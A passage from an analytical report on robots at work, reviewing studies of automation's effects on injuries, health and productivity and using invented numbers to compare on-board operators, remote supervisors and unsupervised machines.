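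Suppose the software flags ten pickers for missing a target of 300 items an hour. A manager checks the records, confirms nine of the warnings, and cancels the tenth because that picker's scanner was faulty. The review prevents an injustice and makes someone answerable for the other nine warnings, but it leaves the target at 300 for all ten pickers.

A manager's approval of each warning is a form of human control over the software, but that control belongs to the employer and gives the picker no more job control. The review may also be a weak check, because the manager sees the same figures that produced the warning, may have a productivity target too, and must more often justify overruling the system than agreeing with it.

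A right to contest gives workers somewhat more control, especially if an independent reviewer can lower the target as well as cancel the penalty. But it addresses complaints one at a time, after the strain has begun. Bargaining over the target before the system starts would give pickers a share of control over it, as the American dock contract gives dockworkers over crane staffing. The agreed pace could still be too fast for some pickers.

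To have individual control, workers need options at the station itself, such as a pause that stops the timer as well as the shelves, or the chance to swap tasks when an arm starts to ache. Social Europe cites an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to be sure of the same result in a warehouse that runs at nine seconds an item. At that speed, five minutes of extra rest an hour reduces a picker's output by about 33 items, or 8 per cent, unless the picker works faster afterwards.

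## Injuries and output across industries, and how to weigh them

The warehouse results come from one company whose robots bring shelves to people. Economists have also studied the effects of robots across whole economies, where most robots are factory arms that weld, lift or paint behind a fence. Most of them found fewer injuries, but some found more sickness among the workers who stayed.

### American regions and German workers

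Several later studies build on *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022). For the United States, the researchers used injury records that federal OSHA collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly in hazardous industries, between 2005 and 2011. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot makers' association, counts American robots by industry but not by region, so the researchers assigned each industry's robots to local labour markets according to the jobs each area had in 1990. An area with many car workers counts as heavily exposed when American carmakers buy robots.

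Local conditions might affect both robot purchases and injuries. Gihleb and colleagues therefore used only the part of American exposure to robots that they could predict from robot use in the same industries in nine European countries, because local conditions in the United States should not affect European robot purchases.

They found that an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, or one standard deviation, reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 1.8), which is 16 per cent of the average. The fall came from manufacturing. Because these are rates per worker, a smaller workforce cannot by itself explain the fall.

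Milder injuries fell, including those that put people on lighter duties, but injuries that kept people off work did not fall significantly. Amazon's robotic warehouses, by contrast, had fewer severe injuries and more mild ones. Records of days off work may be unreliable, so the American data do not establish whether robots prevented the more serious injuries.

The same one-standard-deviation increase in robots raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5 per cent and days of poor mental health by 14.9 per cent, but had no significant effect on suicide. The actual rise in robots over the period was much smaller, and would account for increases of about 3 per cent in drug and alcohol deaths and 4 per cent in days of poor mental health. Gihleb and colleagues attribute these harms to pressure and fear in the labour market.

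The researchers followed 6,228 German workers in a long-running survey from 1994 to 2016. A one-standard-deviation increase in robots lowered the chance of reporting a disability by 5 per cent and of having a very physically demanding job by 4 per cent. It had no significant effect on mental strain or on satisfaction with work or life. Their explanation is that new service jobs made up for lost factory jobs in Germany, and that young people entering work made most of the shift. If they are right, the American deaths came from job insecurity, and no stop button or supervisor would have prevented them. But the German survey doesn't record causes of death, so it can't show that Germany avoided this harm.

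### Newer studies

Most studies of other countries find that robots reduce accidents. Filomena and Principe (2025), in *Robot Adoption and Occupational Health*, linked robots to fewer fatal and non-fatal accidents in Italy between 2008 and 2018, mainly among men. In South Korea, the central bank found that 9.95 more robots per 1,000 workers were associated with 8 per cent fewer injuries and 16.9 per cent fewer permanent disabilities, according to The Korea Times (2023).

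The size of the effect varies widely. The American estimate works out at roughly 12 per cent fewer injuries for each extra robot per 1,000 workers, and the Korean one at less than 1 per cent. The first robots in a factory may take over the most dangerous jobs, so later ones would prevent fewer injuries. The American figure may also reflect other differences between regions that the method did not remove.

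*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to confidential records of American disability claims. Between 2004 and 2016, each extra robot per 1,000 workers reduced applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. The fall was largest among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment rose. Easier work may have kept them healthy, or better job prospects may have given people with bad backs less reason to apply. The study can't separate the two explanations. It is also largely about car-making areas, because carmakers installed 81 per cent of the new robots.

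The main contrary evidence is *Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025), which uses Norwegian data on firms' robot imports and their workers' sick leave. It follows people who stayed at the same firm from three years before the first robot until four years after, and compares them with workers at firms that bought robots at least five years later. Sick leave rose by 1.7 days a year, or 14 per cent, and by almost five days for workers with routine tasks. For these workers, the clearest increase was in muscle and joint complaints. Leave for injuries rose significantly only among engineers and technicians, a group that includes the people who maintain the robots.

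The Norwegian results don't necessarily contradict the American ones. Shoulder pain that builds up over months may lead to sick leave in Norway, which pays full wages for up to a year, but not appear in an American injury log. The pattern also fits what happens in warehouses and behind factory fences, where workers who keep pace with a machine get strains, while those who repair it are struck by it. Firms that bought robots after 2008 had about half the increase of earlier buyers, so newer robots may be easier to work with.

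Chinese studies disagree more directly. In *Robots as guardians*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robots reduced serious workplace accidents by 0.100 per thousand people, against an average of 0.122. It is hard to believe that factory robots could prevent four-fifths of a city's serious accidents, since many happen in places without robots. Other safety improvements in the same cities may explain part of the fall. The researchers make a good case that job loss was not the cause, calculating in VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025) that people leaving work accounted for less than 2 per cent of the effect. By contrast, *Industrial robots and worker health in China* links robots to worse physical and mental health among manufacturing workers.

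### Whether rules and workers' rights make a difference

*Robot application and occupational injuries* is one of two studies that come closer to measuring the effect of regulation. It covers cities in the Chinese province of Guangdong, where injuries rose in the first two years after robots arrived and then stopped rising. Stronger local safety regulation reduced or eliminated the initial increase. This supports regulating the introduction of robots, but it doesn't show which safety rules worked.

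The European study, *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025), covers 15 manufacturing industries in 18 countries from 2011 to 2019, according to ITIF (2025), an American think tank. In this version, 10 per cent more robots reduced injuries by 1.96 per cent and deaths by 0.066 per cent. The researchers' later summary, IFR's *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, attributes a 3.2 per cent fall in injuries and a 4.3 per cent fall in deaths to the growth in robots. The estimate for deaths looks fragile, because the effect on deaths was about a thirtieth of the effect on injuries in the first version but larger than it in the summary.

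In the later summary, injuries and deaths fell only in high-tech industries, and only where works councils, which represent employees within a firm, have a right to decide some matters jointly with the employer. They did not fall where councils had only a right to be consulted. This is the best statistical support for giving workers some control over new machines. But it compares countries, and Germany and Austria differ from the others in many ways besides their works councils. The grouping also changed between versions. The earlier version sorted countries by how well they protect workers and placed Germany in the middle group, according to Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies*.

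### Robots and productivity

The usual reference on output is a 2018 study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* cites it for the positive effects of robots on productivity and growth. The study covers 17 countries and found no significant effect on employment, as Gihleb and colleagues note. Comparing whole countries is more informative here than looking at one company's results, because a firm's gain can be larger than the economy's. In France and Spain, firms that adopted robots expanded at their competitors' expense, according to Altindag and colleagues.

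As with the dock cranes, a rule requiring an operator would offset part of the gain, because the employer would pay for both the machine and the operator's wage.

### Why these studies don't test a human-control rule

These researchers all compared places or firms that had more robots with others that had fewer, whereas a human-control rule changes whether a person accompanies a given machine. The IFR's count leaves out machines that need a human operator, and most of the robots it includes work in cages. The injury results therefore mainly show the benefit of taking people out of dangerous manual jobs and fencing off the machines that replace them. They can't show whether a tractor working among pickers is safer with a driver.

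A comparison of tractors in California and Arizona could test that, but the injury data are missing.

### An invented example

Without such data, a calculation with invented numbers can at least show which facts matter. Suppose a machine working without supervision injures 3 bystanders per million hours. A remote supervisor would prevent 30 per cent of these injuries. An operator on board would prevent 60 per cent, but would suffer 4 injuries over the same million hours.

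| Per million machine hours | Bystanders injured | Total if the operator suffers 4 injuries | Total if the operator suffers 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in charge | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Remote supervisor | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Operator on board | 1.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 |

Having the operator on board is the best choice if the seat is safe and the worst if it is dangerous. An operator on board protects bystanders best, but if the seat is dangerous, the total would be 4.0 even with no injuries to bystanders, which is worse than having nobody there.

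If *r* is the operator's own injuries, *b* the injuries an unsupervised machine would cause, and *p* and *q* the shares that an operator on board and a remote supervisor would prevent, the operator on board is safer overall than the remote supervisor when

*r* < *b*(*p* − *q*).

Here the right-hand side is 3 × (0.6 − 0.3), or 0.9, so a roll bar and seat belt that brought the operator's risk below 0.9 would reverse the ranking.

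The number of people near the machine matters as much as where the operator sits. In an empty field *b* is close to zero, so an operator on board adds risk and prevents almost no injuries. In a crowded yard, where an unsupervised machine might injure 15 people, even an operator in the dangerous seat would reduce total injuries to 10.0, compared with 10.5 under remote supervision.

The safe seat's advantage also depends on the operator paying attention. If boredom reduced the share of accidents prevented from 60 to 30 per cent, the total with the safe seat would be 2.6, and the remote supervisor would be the better choice again. A better detector would also favour the remote supervisor, because it would leave fewer accidents for the operator to prevent without changing the operator's own risk. If it cut *b* from 3 to 1, the totals would be 1.0 with nobody, 0.7 with a remote supervisor and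 0.9 with an operator in the safe seat.

### One supervisor, several machines

Employers usually want remote supervisors to watch more than one machine. Suppose a supervisor costs $40 an hour and prevents a smaller share of injuries the more machines they watch. The shares are again invented.

| Machines per supervisor | Labour cost per machine hour | Share prevented | Injuries per million machine hours | Wages per injury prevented |
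|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 30% | 2.10 | $44 million |
| 4 | $10 | 24% | 2.28 | $14 million |
| 10 | $4 | 15% | 2.55 | $9 million |
| 20 | $2 | 5% | 2.85 | $13 million |

Assigning ten machines to each supervisor gives the lowest cost per injury prevented, but a supervisor with one machine prevents twice as many injuries per machine hour. A legislator who wants the fewest injuries would therefore choose a different limit from an employer who wants good value. The share of injuries prevented might rise at first as machines are added, since a supervisor with three machines has more to keep them alert than a supervisor with one. Only tests with real supervisors could show at what number of machines the share starts to fall.

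The wages per injury prevented, in the last column, are far higher than the average cost of an injury, for which Gihleb and colleagues use $23,000 in 2007 dollars. If the machine hurt people ten times as often, each injury prevented would cost a tenth as much in wages, but still $900,000 or more. On these numbers, paying someone only to prevent accidents makes sense if many of the accidents are fatal. In practice a supervisor also restarts stuck machines, which may cover the wage, and any injuries prevented then cost nothing extra.

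### What the calculation leaves out

As in the warehouses, the total number of injuries doesn't reflect their severity. Suppose that one in twenty injuries to an on-board operator is fatal, compared with one in four injuries to bystanders, who have nothing around them when the machine hits. Expected deaths per million hours are then 0.75 with nobody in charge, 0.53 with a remote supervisor and 0.50 with an operator on board. Having an operator on board therefore results in slightly fewer deaths than remote supervision, even though it causes the most injuries. For a tractor that tends to roll over, injuries to operators could easily be fatal more often than injuries to bystanders.

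The total also doesn't show who gets hurt. Taking the operator out of the dangerous seat reduces total injuries from 5.2 to 3.0 but raises injuries to bystanders from 1.2 to 3.0. A regulator may reasonably refuse to make bystanders less safe even if the total falls, or may require the employer to spend part of the savings on protecting them.

The calculation leaves out job loss. If job insecurity caused the extra drug and alcohol deaths that Gihleb and colleagues found, a count of injuries per machine hour would not include them, because they happened away from the machines. The calculation also leaves out accountability. Two arrangements with the same number of injuries can differ in whether an injured person finds out what happened and gets compensation.

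The average also doesn't distinguish separate accidents from failures that affect many machines at once. A rate of 3 injuries per million hours could come from a steady series of separate accidents, or from a faulty software update that injures 30 people in one day, once every 10 million hours. On that day, a supervisor with ten machines might manage to stop only one, while ten operators on board could each stop their own. A regulator who looked at the 9 million hours before the update would find no injuries. The statistical approximation used for Monarch's tractors would then wrongly put the rate below one injury per 3 million hours, because it assumes that accidents happen independently.
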